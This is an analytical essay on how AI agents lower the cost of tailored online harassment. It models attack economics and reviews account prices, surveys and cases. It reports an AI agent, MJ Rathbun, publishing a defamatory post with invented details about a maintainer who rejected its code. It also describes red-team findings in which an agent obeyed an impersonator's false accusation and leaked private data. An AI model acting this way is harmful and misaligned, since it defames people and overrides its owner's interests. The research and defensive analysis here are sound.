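Most platforms ask a new user to enter a code sent by text message, which ties each account to a phone number. Sellers with farms of thousands of SIM cards receive these codes in bulk and sell them to people who want fake accounts. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks their prices for codes for more than 500 platforms in every country. Its creators identified 17 sellers and focused on the ten with the most traffic. They calculate the index from four sellers at a time. *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, their paper in *Science*, uses a year of the index's data.

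A typical verification costs around 50 cents, according to the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification.

Prices also vary between platforms. The worldwide average was $1.02 for WhatsApp and $0.89 for Telegram, but only $0.10 for X and Instagram and $0.11 for TikTok and LinkedIn. Users of WhatsApp and Telegram can see one another's phone numbers, so an account meant to look local needs a local number. On Facebook, a buyer can register an account wherever it is cheapest and use it anywhere. Expensive SIM cards therefore protect people in Japan better from strangers on WhatsApp than from strangers on Facebook.

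Prices before elections fit this explanation. The University of Cambridge team found that prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp in the 30 days before 61 national elections. They found no such link for Facebook or Instagram, where a campaign can use accounts from any country.

Failed attempts can also push the price of a successful verification above the listed price. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large seller and over 90% with another. Much of the gap was due to the type of phone number. Virtual numbers are cheap, but many platforms block them, while physical SIM cards require large banks of phones. At $0.26 per attempt, a buyer who also pays for failures spends $0.29 per success with the better seller and $1.24 with the worse one. The platform may still close the verified account within days.

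Accounts stay cheap despite the cost of phones and SIM cards because sellers spread that cost across many accounts. A seller can use one SIM card to verify accounts on hundreds of platforms, recover the card's cost by selling accounts on popular apps such as Facebook and Telegram, and profit from the rest. A harasser who needs 20 accounts therefore pays very little towards the equipment.

A year of data is too short to show a long-term trend in account prices. But sellers' main expenses are SIM cards and phones, and a cheaper language model does not reduce the price of either, so accounts make up a growing share of an attack's cost as models get cheaper. Twenty verifications at the Japanese price would cost about $99, more than twice as much as the model and human supervision together. For a campaign that starts with 3,000 accounts, in line with the few thousand that Recorded Future's seller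 described, verification would cost $780 at the American price before any failures.

Attackers can also pay for posts from accounts that someone else controls. The University of Cambridge page cites a 2022 study in which about €10 bought 200 fake comments on a social media post. Each comment cost about five cents, about half what it costs the agent in the bill to deliver one message. Agents have therefore not made generic abuse cheaper to deliver, but they have made abuse that draws on research about the victim much cheaper.

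### The risk of prison now outweighs the other costs

At a one-in-1,000 chance of conviction, the expected penalty is about five times all the other costs on the Luna bill combined. Both the chance of conviction and the length of the sentence are uncertain. The 80-month sentence comes from one serious case, and a milder campaign would probably bring a shorter one. However, the estimate measures the penalty in lost pay, which leaves out most of what people dread about prison.

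The expected penalty equals an attacker's other costs when the chance of conviction is about one in 1,200 for a campaign run by hand, or about one in 5,000 for one run with Luna. If the real chance is even 1%, the expected penalty was already the largest cost of a campaign run by hand, at $3,200 compared with about $265 for everything else. Agents have therefore removed most of the second-largest cost, but not the largest, for an attacker within reach of the police.

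Many harassers, probably including the caller in the KIRO 7 case, don't weigh the risk at all, and an agent mainly saves them time and energy. The threat of prison also means little to a paid attacker in a country that will not prosecute or extradite. That attacker's largest costs are the accounts and the remaining hour of human work, and both cost less per victim if the attacker can reuse the set-up and some of the accounts in several campaigns.

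Agents could also raise or lower an attacker's chance of being caught, and it is hard to tell which. A hosted model leaves records with its supplier that investigators could use, but an agent can also make its owner harder to trace, as in the MJ Rathbun case. Even a small change in that chance would matter more than further cuts in model prices. Lowering the chance of conviction from 1% to 0.9% would be worth $320 to an attacker facing an 80-month sentence, while using Luna in place of ten hours of human work saves about $200.

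## How would lower costs change the number of attacks and the choice of targets?

If an attack takes one hour instead of ten, more people with a grudge will carry one out. How many more depends on how much they want to hurt the other person, which nobody has measured. A simple model can show how the number varies with the assumptions. Research on ordinary cybercrime is a better guide than a model to who the new victims would be.

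### The attack threshold

A person who weighs up an attack will go ahead when

q × v > c + e.

Here v is what a successful attack is worth to the attacker in dollars, q is the chance that it succeeds, c is its cost and e is the expected penalty. An attack is worth attempting only if v exceeds the attack threshold, (c + e) / q. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016), Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, uses nearly the same rule for criminals who want money. Their average gain, counting the attacks that fail, must exceed their average cost. Herley argues that cost is what mainly limits attackers. He points out that if attacks were free, it would be hard to explain why there is so little spam.

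For a harasser, v is the most he would pay to see the victim frightened, silenced or sacked. As an illustration, assume that the median v among people with a grudge against someone is $5, and that v follows a lognormal distribution (its logarithm follows a bell curve) with a spread, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, of 2. About two-thirds of these people then value success at between 70 cents and $37, and about one in 44 values it at more than $270. Customers of vDOS, a large booter, paid a few dollars per attack, so $5 is a plausible order of magnitude, though those customers were keener than most people with a grudge.

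Suppose also that half of attacks succeed, that accounts cost $5, and that the expected penalty is $10, such as a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $10,000. Six hours of manual work costs $150. The threshold is then ($150 + $5 + $10) / 0.5, or $330, and 1.8% of people with a grudge are above it. If an agent does the work for $2, the threshold falls to $34, and 16.9% are above it. The number of attackers rises about ninefold, although labour is 75 times cheaper.

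The rise in attacks is smaller than the fall in the price of labour mainly because the other $15 of an attack's cost hasn't changed, so the total cost falls only tenfold, from $165 to $17. If accounts were free and nobody feared punishment, the share who attack would rise about 27-fold, from 2.0% to 54.4%.

That $15 now makes up nearly 90% of the cost, so small obstacles matter more than they used to. Adding $10 to the price of accounts would deter 31% of the people who attack using an agent, but only 7% of those who attack by hand.

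### How much the answer depends on the assumptions

The next table changes one or two assumptions at a time. Its last three rows use the costs of the month-long campaign priced earlier, with $15 for accounts. That campaign takes more work than the one in the example and has a much larger expected penalty of $320.

| Assumptions | Threshold, by hand | Threshold, with an agent | Share who attack, by hand | Share who attack, with an agent | Rise |
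| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | $330 | $34 | 1.8% | 16.9% | 9 times |
| No account cost or penalty | $300 | $4 | 2.0% | 54.4% | 27 times |
| Spread of 3 | $330 | $34 | 8.1% | 26.1% | 3 times |
| Spread of 1 | $330 | $34 | 0.0014% | 2.8% | About 2,000 times |
| Month-long campaign | $1,170 | $763 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.9 times |
| Same, no fear of punishment | $530 | $123 | 1.0% | 5.5% | 6 times |
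| Same, with the set-up already paid for | $530 | $73 | 1.0% | 9.1% | 9 times |

The spread matters most. With a spread of 1, only about 14 people in a million want revenge enough to do the work by hand, so almost any number of new attackers is a huge proportional increase. With a spread of 3, many people were already willing to do it by hand, so the proportional increase is smaller. The median matters too, since raising it to $50 gives about a threefold increase and lowering it to 50 cents gives about a thirtyfold one. Nobody knows the true spread or median, so the figure of nine is an illustration of the model, not a forecast.

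The last three rows are more informative. An agent less than doubles the number of attackers among people who take the risk of prison seriously, because prison was already the largest cost, but the number rises six to nine times among people who don't. Most of the growth should therefore come from attackers the law can't reach and people who never think about getting caught.

The model also sets everyone's labour at $25 an hour, as though anyone could do the work. People who write badly in the victim's language, or don't know how to find a stranger's employer, faced a much higher cost before agents existed, so the threshold has fallen further for them than the table shows.

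### How often each attacker strikes

The total number of attacks also depends on how many each attacker makes. In the month-long campaign, writing and sending a message by hand took two minutes, worth 83 cents, while the agent does both for about 11 cents. An attacker who keeps going until the next message isn't worth its cost will therefore send more messages. When every target gets the same message, sending more costs almost nothing. Once an attacker has the infrastructure, ten million phishing emails cost negligibly more than five million, according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*.

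Economists have measured how the price of hurting others affects how much people do it, but only in the laboratory. In *Do Non-strategic Sanctions Obey the Law of Demand?* (Anderson and Putterman, 2003), 216 students played a game in groups of three. Each student received ten experimental dollars, worth 25 US cents apiece, and decided how many to put into a shared fund. Every dollar in the fund paid 60 experimental cents to each member, so the group gained from contributions but the contributor lost 40 cents. The students then saw what the others had given and could pay to destroy some of their earnings. No two students met more than once, so nobody could profit by punishing a selfish player to make them contribute more later.

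The researchers varied the price of destroying one dollar of another student's earnings.

| Price of destroying a dollar | Average amount destroyed, per target |
| --- | --- |
| $1.20 | $0.38 |
| $0.60 | $0.49 |
| $0.10 | $1.62 |
| $0.05 | $1.95 |
| Free | Over $3 |

When the price fell 24-fold, from $1.20 to five cents, the damage rose about fivefold. If harassment followed the same pattern, the fall in total cost from $165 to $17 would roughly triple the number of attacks. The average damage includes students who destroyed nothing, so the threefold rise covers both new attackers and extra attacks by existing ones. It is still well below the model's ninefold rise in attackers alone.

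Carpenter (2006), in *The demand for punishment*, ran a similar experiment with 72 students, at prices from 25 cents to $4 per dollar destroyed. They also did more damage when it was cheaper, but the damage rose by a smaller proportion than the price fell. Both experiments suggest that the number of attacks will rise proportionally less than their cost falls.

This evidence applies only loosely to harassment. The students were mostly punishing free riders, the sums were tiny, and Anderson and Putterman didn't let anyone destroy more than the target had earned. A man who wants to ruin his former partner probably responds less to price than a student annoyed about 60 cents. The jump in punishment when the price drops from five cents to zero may be the most relevant result, because someone whose agent already runs on a flat monthly subscription pays nothing extra for another message.

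### Why most people have escaped so far

In one survey, 20% of people had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password, yet far fewer than 20% lose their savings to hackers. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains this gap by arguing that guessing dogs' names is a good way to rob one particular person, but that an attacker would struggle to make a living from it.

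In their example, a bank account holds $100. Suppose 1% of customers use their dog's name as their banking password, and software can discover the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. An attacker then gets into one account for every million people he tries. If a hundred attackers have the same idea, they all get into the same account and share the $100. Careless people are therefore safe as long as there are too few of them for the stolen money to cover the cost of the search.

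An agent makes the search cheaper, but that alone doesn't make the attack profitable. At ten cents a profile, the estimate used earlier for GPT-6 Luna, researching a million people would cost $100,000 and yield $100. If the agent could also discover half of the dogs' names and half of the usernames, the same $100,000 would open 2,500 accounts holding $250,000. The dossiers that Paleka and colleagues' agent compiled are a reason to take that possibility seriously, although banks block many fraudulent transfers and competition would still reduce the profit.

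None of this protects someone from a personal enemy. Florêncio and Herley assume that attackers want only money and don't know their victims, and they explicitly leave out revenge and jealousy. An attacker who is after one person, such as a former partner, looks for whatever weakness that person has, however rare, and may already know personal details like the name of their dog.

People who attack to hurt someone also have less reason than thieves to avoid a victim whom others are already attacking. Thieves who break into the same account must divide the money, so each extra thief makes the victim less attractive to the rest. But ten people who hate the same streamer may each enjoy the streamer's distress as much as if they had caused all of it alone, and a crowd probably makes joining in feel safer.

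### Why scammers tell unbelievable stories

Scammers who email strangers offering a share of a fortune have a reason to say the money is in Nigeria, even though that story is notorious, according to *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012). The paper cites a catalogue of these emails in which 51% gave Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named some other West African country. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a long correspondence that takes up the scammer's time. The worst outcome for the scammer is a person who writes back for weeks and then sees through it, so it helps to tell a ridiculous story that puts off everyone except the few who are likely to pay.

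Herley calls a target viable if attacking that person yields a profit. If d is the share of people who are viable, G the net gain from each one and C the cost of an attack, attacking everyone pays only when

d > C / (G + C).

If 1% of people are viable targets, the gain has to be at least 99 times the cost for an attacker to break even by attacking everyone. When the gain is smaller, he needs some way to choose targets, and will make mistakes. Herley considers an attacker who can tell viable people from non-viable ones 90% of the time, and whose gain is nine times the cost. This attacker does best by attacking 24.6% of the population if one person in ten is viable, but just 1.6% if one in a hundred is. In the second case, he misses two-thirds of the viable people.

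Herley varied the number of viable victims, but the same formula can be used to calculate the effect of cheaper attacks. If one person in a hundred is still viable and the cost of an attack falls by a factor of ten, the most profitable strategy is to attack about 17.5% of the population, 11 times as many people as before. The number of viable victims reached rises only 2.4 times, because most of the additional targets would never pay. For each viable victim, the attacker now bothers about 21 people for nothing, up from about four.

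An extortionist who publishes accusations faces the same choice. If a target refuses to pay, he loses a few cents, but the target still has a false accusation online. Cheaper attacks would therefore raise the externality ratio, the harm done for each dollar the attacker earns.

Attackers can also tolerate errors by the software. Carlini and colleagues note that if a model gets 10% of its attacks wrong, a criminal loses only about 10% of the value. A legitimate business could hardly use a tool that invented facts about one customer in ten, but someone publishing smears may find that an invented fact works as well as a true one.

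The same change weakens one of Herley's suggested defences. "Scam-baiters" pretend to fall for scams in order to waste the scammer's time. In his model, even a modest number of these fake victims can ruin a scam whose real victims are rare, but only if correspondence is expensive. If an agent writes the scammer's replies, a week of wasted correspondence costs very little, and the scammer can also tell a more believable story.

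### When tailoring pays

A broadcast attack sends the same material to many people, while a tailored attack uses material made for one victim. Switching to a tailored attack is worthwhile for the attacker when the gain in q × v exceeds the added cost.

Tailoring spam to each recipient would earn the spammer very little extra per email. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley (2010) notes that the Storm campaign made $2,800 in sales from 350 million emails, less than a thousandth of a cent per email. He also cites an experiment in which 16% of people fell for a generic phishing email and 72% for a tailored one, 4.5 times as many. If tailoring improved Storm's results as much, a spammer could afford to spend only about $0.00002 more on each email.

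Writing a personalized message with a language model still costs more than Herley's limit. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), a study of phishing emails that draw on the target's social media posts, puts the cost of writing one at $0.002 to $0.004. At GPT-6 Luna's prices, a message of the length the study reports for GPT-4 would cost about $0.00016, or eight times Herley's limit, excluding research on the recipient. Pharmacy spam is therefore likely to stay generic, but a fraud that makes 100 times as much per victim as pharmacy spam could easily pay for the writing.

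Estimates for phishing support this. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) compared the hourly profit from several methods. Generic phishing by hand never paid as well as an average job, while phishing with AI-tailored emails usually did. Full automation paid best, and adding a skilled person lowered the profit. The study left out the time needed to turn a click into money, so its profit estimates are probably all too high, but the ranking may still be right.

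For harassment, even a small benefit from tailoring is enough to justify the cost. Suppose a generic insult has a 10% chance of achieving what the attacker wants, and researching the victim raises it to 50%. Research and writing took seven hours by hand, or $175, so tailoring was worthwhile only for an attacker who valued success at more than about $440. With Luna those two tasks cost 25 cents, so tailoring is worthwhile for anyone who values success at more than 63 cents. If research raised the chance only to 12%, tailoring would still be worthwhile for anyone who values success at more than $12.50.

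Anyone angry enough to pay for accounts and risk a penalty has a v well above those figures. The switch to tailored abuse is therefore a safer prediction than an increase in the number of attackers, because it holds however v is distributed. Harm could grow a good deal even if the number of attackers did not, since a threat that names the victim's child is worse than an anonymous insult.

### From public figures to private people

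Tailored attacks used to be mainly a problem for the rich and famous. Herley calculates that an attacker who spends an hour of minimum-wage labour on each person could reach 386 people for the $2,800 that Storm's campaign earned. Someone who can reach so few has to recognise and choose victims worth far more than average, because an hour spent on anyone else is wasted. Wealth and fame help the attacker choose because both are visible and highly concentrated. Fewer than 2% of Americans have more than the average wealth, and by one estimate 2% of poets get half of all the attention given to poets.

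With an agent, the same $2,800 would pay for profiling about 13,000 people and sending each of them one tailored message, excluding the cost of accounts. That is 35 times as many people as Herley's attacker could reach, though still far fewer than 350 million. An attacker who can target 13,000 people can go well beyond celebrities, to local officials, head teachers and the owners of small firms.

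Lower costs let an extortionist profit from smaller payments. If one victim in 100 pays and each attack takes $175 of labour, he needs more than $17,500 from each victim who pays. If an attack costs $2, he needs more than $200. Many more people can pay $200 than $17,500, and those who can pay only the smaller sum are less likely to have a lawyer.

People with personal grudges have always attacked private individuals, so their choice of victim won't change much. The new risk to private individuals comes mostly from strangers, who until now had no reason to spend hours on them. Herley considers only attacks made for money and leaves open who is most at risk from other attacks.

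Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It till you make it*, studied restaurant reviews on Yelp, using the reviews that Yelp's software had filtered out as suspicious as a stand-in for fakes. About 16% of reviews were filtered, and the share had grown over time. Restaurants became more likely to receive hostile fake reviews when they faced more competition, so even a little-known restaurant can be a target if a rival would gain from its customers going elsewhere.

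This evidence is imperfect because Yelp's software may filter out some honest complaints and miss the best fakes. Luca and Zervas checked their results against a separate set of businesses that Yelp had caught trying to buy reviews, and found a similar pattern. That check tells us more about businesses that praise themselves than about those that smear others.

Luca and Zervas also found that restaurants were more likely to fake reviews for themselves when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones, presumably because one more review makes a bigger difference in those cases. For the same reason, little-known businesses should be easier to damage. A single one-star review lowers a restaurant with five reviews from an average of 4.5 stars to 3.9, but barely changes the average of a restaurant that has 200 reviews and the same starting average.

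Private people, like the restaurant with five reviews, have little written about them. A false article about a dental nurse may be the first thing a new employer finds, while one about a senator would sit among thousands of genuine articles. For a reputation attack, q can therefore be higher against an unknown person than a famous one. Once research and writing cost little, the people most exposed are probably private people who stand in someone's way, such as tenants in a dispute, witnesses, volunteer moderators and junior employees.

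### What could hold the numbers down

Many people don't want to hurt anyone, even when it costs them nothing. About a quarter of Anderson and Putterman's students never destroyed any of another student's money. Even when destruction was free, the rest mostly targeted students who had contributed less than their share. If a quarter of people with a grudge would never attack, the shares who attack in the baseline example fall from 1.8% to 1.4% by hand and from 16.9% to 12.7% with an agent. The number of attackers still rises ninefold. People who would never attack limit the total number of attackers, but they do little to slow its growth until it nears that limit.

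Limited attention could offset more of the increase, because it lowers the chance of success as attacks multiply. An employer may investigate a single anonymous accusation, but will probably start throwing them away if they arrive every week. If this cut q from 50% to 10%, the threshold with an agent would rise back from $34 to $170. Only 3.9% of people with a grudge would then attack, about twice as many as did so by hand. To cancel the whole increase, q would have to fall to about 5%.

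Direct evidence that audiences react this way to smears is scarce, but something similar has happened in other kinds of online crime. Herley argues that mass attacks lower the value of what criminals steal. So many criminals were collecting passwords that they had more than they could use, and access to a stranger's email account was probably worth less than before.

Discounting anonymous claims also does harm, because some of them are true. An employer who ignores every unsigned accusation will miss those from employees who are afraid to sign. Scepticism also doesn't help victims of threats, who may be terrified even if they doubt parts of the threat, and police can't safely disregard a report of a shooting even if the last one was a hoax.

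Better filters also reduce q. Florêncio and Herley think that detection by a bank or another service provider may be a better investment than anything its customers can do themselves, because it protects careful and careless people alike. But to hold a harasser who sends 150 messages to a 5% chance of getting even one through, a filter that judges each message separately would have to stop 99.97% of them. A filter that recognises the attacker's accounts and blocks everything they send doesn't have to be nearly as accurate about each message.

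## What has been observed so far?

If research and writing cost almost nothing, we would expect more attackers, more abuse tailored to its victim, and more victims who are not famous. By December 2026 it was clear that an agent could carry out a tailored attack on a private person, but nobody had shown that agents had increased the number of such attacks.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

The best-documented case is still that of Scott Shambaugh, who described it in four posts on The Shamblog. Volunteers at the software library Matplotlib were receiving a lot of poor code written with AI, so they had begun to require that a person who understood each change take part in submitting it. MJ Rathbun was an AI agent running on OpenClaw, free software that lets an AI model use a computer and online accounts unattended. In February 2026, the agent submitted a change meant to make Matplotlib faster,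 and Shambaugh rejected it under that policy.

He had written up the task as an exercise for new programmers, which took longer than fixing the problem himself would have. The volunteers later decided the improvement was too fragile to be worth making, so they would not have accepted the code from a person either.

The agent responded with a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog. It accused him of hypocrisy and mixed what it had found about him with invented details. In a second post, it listed lessons from the episode, including that research is "weaponizable". It later apologised but left the original attack online.

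The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. In a statement published by The Shamblog, the operator claimed to have supervised the agent with replies of five to ten words, often telling it to respond to people without asking first. When the agent reported that its post had drawn criticism, the operator told it to act more professionally and left it running for six days after the attack.

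The operator also released the file that set the agent's personality. It described the agent as a programming "God" and contained instructions to have strong opinions and not back down when right, but also not to be an asshole or leak private information. It contained no instruction to attack anyone, and Shambaugh saw no sign of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

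Shambaugh put a 75% chance on the agent having acted alone, 20% on the operator having ordered or approved the attack, and 5% on a person having pretended to be an agent. His best evidence is the agent's activity on the code-hosting site GitHub. The Shamblog shows that the agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours in. Software was therefore very likely doing the work, though the operator could still have instructed it.

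Unless the 5% possibility is true, an agent did the research and writing, the two tasks whose cost has fallen most. Shambaugh is also the kind of person cheaper attacks should put at risk, a volunteer little known to the public who stood in the way of something the attacker wanted. But one famous case can't show that such people have become common targets. Programmers and technology reporters follow such disputes closely, so a similar attack on someone in another line of work would probably have received much less attention.

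The attack failed to get the code accepted, but it was more effective at damaging Shambaugh's reputation. The Shamblog reports that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked to the agent's blog instead of his own account of events. This is his informal impression and covers only people who chose to comment, so it is a poor measure of how many readers believed the accusations. It does suggest that people who know nothing else about the victim are easier to persuade.

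He was also unusually well prepared. He had used similar agents and quickly recognised that a machine had written the post, so he did not fear that an obsessive stranger might come after him. He had already removed his details from data brokers, and he had time to publish a reply the next day.

The technology news site Ars Technica then covered the story and attributed quotations to Shambaugh that he had never written. His blog blocks AI crawlers, and he guessed that a chatbot had failed to open the page and made the quotations up. Ars Technica withdrew the article and admitted that AI had produced the quotations, and its senior AI reporter apologised. The invented quotations were sympathetic to him, but the episode shows how AI can add falsehoods to the public record about someone even when nobody means any harm.

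Shambaugh wanted to know whether chatbots would repeat the accusations, so he asked several to research the affair. Their safety filters often ended the conversation. Two readers thought the cause was probably not the subject but text that people had posted all over the agent's pages, which makes Anthropic's models stop responding. Either way, his test can't show what a chatbot would tell an employer who asked about him.

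Shambaugh warned that one person with a hundred agents could harm thousands of people, but his case is not evidence that anyone has done so. He also described the attack as untraceable. "Hard to trace" is more accurate, because he later found a few clues to the operator's location and background, which he chose not to publish.

### Networks of accounts run by agents

The clearest evidence of agents working at scale comes from political influence campaigns. Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported in a New York Times investigation, *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, that groups in Iran, China and Israel had used agents at every stage of their campaigns. According to unnamed American officials and security researchers, the groups downloaded Chinese open-weight models to run hundreds of agents. The agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook,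 X and TikTok and filled them with false posts about politics.

*Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a syndicated version of the article, traces the Iranian and Chinese campaigns to governments and two Israeli campaigns to private companies. The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans and attracted nearly 80,000 followers in the first half of 2026. They also tagged journalists and politicians in hostile comments, which puts the comments in front of them. This is the closest any campaign came to harassment, but the article does not mention threats or attempts to silence anyone.

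The officials and researchers described the campaigns as crude, and figures from IntelEye, one of the Israeli companies, fit this description. Its co-founder, Maor Sellek, said it had bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to agents, but only about 1,000 worked, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). The agents commented on posts to increase engagement, without much success. Sellek said the project was defensive research into how people might misuse weakly protected models.

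An American official said instead that IntelEye's agents created thousands of accounts themselves and posted both for and against the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, before a national election. IntelEye has an interest in making the campaign sound small and harmless. If its figures are right, nine out of ten accounts were useless. At ten cents per account, roughly the price of phone verification for X or Instagram, each working account would have cost $1. An agent can write many posts for $1, so the figures support the prediction that accounts remain an obstacle when text is nearly free.

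Other influence campaigns have not grown. *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, by the American contractor Two Six Technologies, compares the activity of fake accounts promoting Russia or China on X in 2024, 2025 and 2026, using software the company's analysts trained to recognise them. The number of posts fell by half, while the number of active fake accounts promoting each country stayed between 5,000 and 11,000.

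The posts became more elaborate over the same period. The share of original posts with images more than quadrupled among pro-Russia accounts and doubled among pro-China ones. Pro-Russia accounts used a median of six languages, up from two in 2024, probably with AI translation. DiResta argues that AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of influence campaigns, but on X only the quality seems to have risen. This is roughly what one would expect if text had become cheaper to produce but accounts had not become cheaper to open. Two Six suggests that the operators may lack the skill to open accounts with AI agents, or that X may be good at stopping them.

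The analysts applied one method to all three years, so improvements in detection can't have created a false rise. But the software may have missed more accounts in 2026, because many had begun to post more slowly and to go quiet for long stretches, as a person does when asleep. The study also left out throwaway accounts that spread a single story, and a harasser would be more likely to use accounts of that kind.

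Personal attacks on the American president and other Americans rose by 264% between 2024 and 2026, even though the fake accounts were posting less. Two Six thinks this was probably because Moscow had lost hope that President Trump would force Ukraine to accept a settlement. Attacks on named people can therefore increase for reasons unrelated to their cost.

### What agents do in the laboratory

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenClaw agents their own email accounts, file storage and access to the chat service Discord. Four used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. The paper describes eleven cases that exposed a weakness and five in which the agents resisted.

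In the case most like a reputation attack, a researcher posed as the owner of an agent called Ash. She told Ash that a man, whom she had invented, was trying to harm its owner and all Jews, and asked it to spread the word as widely as possible. Ash emailed everyone on its contact list and others, and within minutes several recipients were asking her about the message. Ash also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for agents, but its account was temporarily suspended for an unrelated reason.

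An attacker who takes over someone else's agent pays nothing for the model or the accounts. The attack is also more likely to succeed, because the messages come from a sender the recipients already know. The cost estimates for the month-long campaign are based on attackers paying for their own agents, so they may be too high for someone who can hijack one.

An agent can also give away its owner's private information, which would help a harasser research a target. One agent refused to reveal a Social Security number when a stranger asked for it directly, but later passed on the whole email that contained it, along with bank and medical details.

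When left alone, the agents rarely took initiative and often asked for instructions, even when their owners had told them to work independently. They also needed a lot of human help to open email accounts. Some of these problems came from bugs in OpenClaw, whose scheduled tasks often failed to run. MJ Rathbun, an agent that used the same software that month, worked for 59 hours, so probably not every agent had these problems.

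Shapira and colleagues wanted to establish that certain agent failures can happen, and a single example is enough for that. They were not trying to measure how often agents fail and did not record every unsuccessful attempt, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from the eleven cases.

Padhi, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured attack success rates in *Echoes of Human Malice in Agents*. In their Online Harassment Agentic Benchmark, one copy of a model played a harasser and another played the victim for up to ten turns. The researchers based the conversations on real abusive posts from Instagram and Twitter. Another AI model checked each turn for eight types of harassment, including insults, threats and sexual harassment. The table shows the results.

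| What the researchers did | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gave the model the role and goal of a harasser | 39% | 64% |
| Also supplied an earlier abusive conversation | Nearly 100% | 64% |
| Also asked the model to plan its replies | 81% to 98% | 57% to 61% |
| Trained the model on abusive conversations | 99% | 97% |

Training made a large difference to Gemini. The trained version succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 39% for the untrained version given a plain request. The paper's summary makes the effect look negligible because it compares the 99% with a 98% result for the untrained version, which comes from a test in which the model was also planning its replies.

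Most of the abuse was simple. When Llama had only a role and a goal, insults appeared in 51% of cases and threats or blackmail in 4%. People can write insults quickly without AI, so the benchmark provides little evidence about the research and tailoring that agents have made much cheaper. It is more useful for studying persistence. Without extra training, Llama insulted its victim in about 41% of first turns and 13% of fifth turns. After training, it did so in 42% of first turns and 68% of fifth turns, so a trained model would be better suited to a long campaign.

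Both models are now old. A more recent test, *Agentic Relationship Harm* (2026), covered 20 situations in which the user was the attacker, involving tactics such as sustained pressure and repeated contact. The system gave harmful help in six of them, or 30%. A safeguard designed for this kind of abuse cut that to zero. With only 20 situations, sampling error alone means the true rate without the safeguard could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%.

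These rates don't measure how many attacks occur, which also depends on how many people try, how often they retry after a refusal, and how many messages get past the platform. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of working, someone who tries five times has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Halving the rate to 15% would lower that only to 56%. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model that refuses once may keep refusing and its supplier may close the account. Still, retrying can raise the chance of success, so a refusal deters a person acting on impulse more than a determined one.

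### Are more people being harassed?

Surveys of victims avoid some of the problems with counting attacks, because they don't depend on anyone detecting or removing the abuse. The longest recent American series comes from the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism and other hatred. The table draws on ADL's *Online Hate and Harassment* (2023), a 2024 ADL press release, an earlier Pew Research Center survey described by The Pew Charitable Trusts, Incogni's *Online Abuse Against American Women is Escalating* (2026), YouGov's *Have you ever personally been a victim of cyberbullying* (2025) and, from New Zealand, Netsafe's *Online hate speech* (2025).

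| Survey | What it measured | Results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pew Research Center | US adults ever harassed online | 41% in 2020, about the same as in 2017 |
| ADL | US adults ever harassed online | 40% in 2022, 52% in 2023, 56% in 2024 |
| ADL | US adults harassed in the past year | 23% in 2022, 33% in 2023 |
| Incogni | US women who had experienced online abuse | Nearly one in four in the first survey, 27% a year later |
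| YouGov | US adults ever cyberbullied | 20% in 2025 |
| Netsafe | New Zealanders who received hate speech in the past year | 11% in 2018, 15% in 2019 and 2020, 13% in 2023, 12% in 2025 |

Survey results depend heavily on how the question is worded. ADL's lifetime figure for harassment is nearly three times YouGov's for cyberbullying, presumably because many people who have received abuse would not call it bullying. The gap is not evidence that harassment fell between 2024 and 2025, because measuring a trend requires asking the same question repeatedly.

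The largest rise came too early for agents to have caused it. ADL carried out its 2023 survey in March and April of that year and asked about the previous 12 months. ChatGPT did not exist for most of that period. Another rise of the same size after 2026 would therefore not be enough to show that agents caused it. Part of the 2023 rise may reflect a change in how people answered. The lifetime figure rose by 12 points in a year, which would mean that more than a third of the people harassed that year had never been harassed before, unless some respondents had started to describe old experiences differently.

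ADL's *Online Hate and Harassment* (2024) found that severe harassment had risen by four points to 22%. It links the results mainly to the surge in antisemitism after Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023. It also mentions weaker enforcement by platforms and generative AI as possible causes, but a survey of this kind can't show how much each contributed.

Incogni's result is more recent, and its survey of 10,000 women is large enough that a four-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance. But Incogni published it in March 2026, about five weeks after OpenClaw appeared, so it provides little evidence about agents of that kind. Two surveys are also too few to establish a trend, and Incogni has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a service that removes people's personal data from the web. In New Zealand, Netsafe found that the share of people who received hate speech fell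 by one point between 2023 and 2025, well within the margin of error. Netsafe asked only about abuse directed at someone's identity or beliefs, so its figures would miss many victims of a vengeful former partner.

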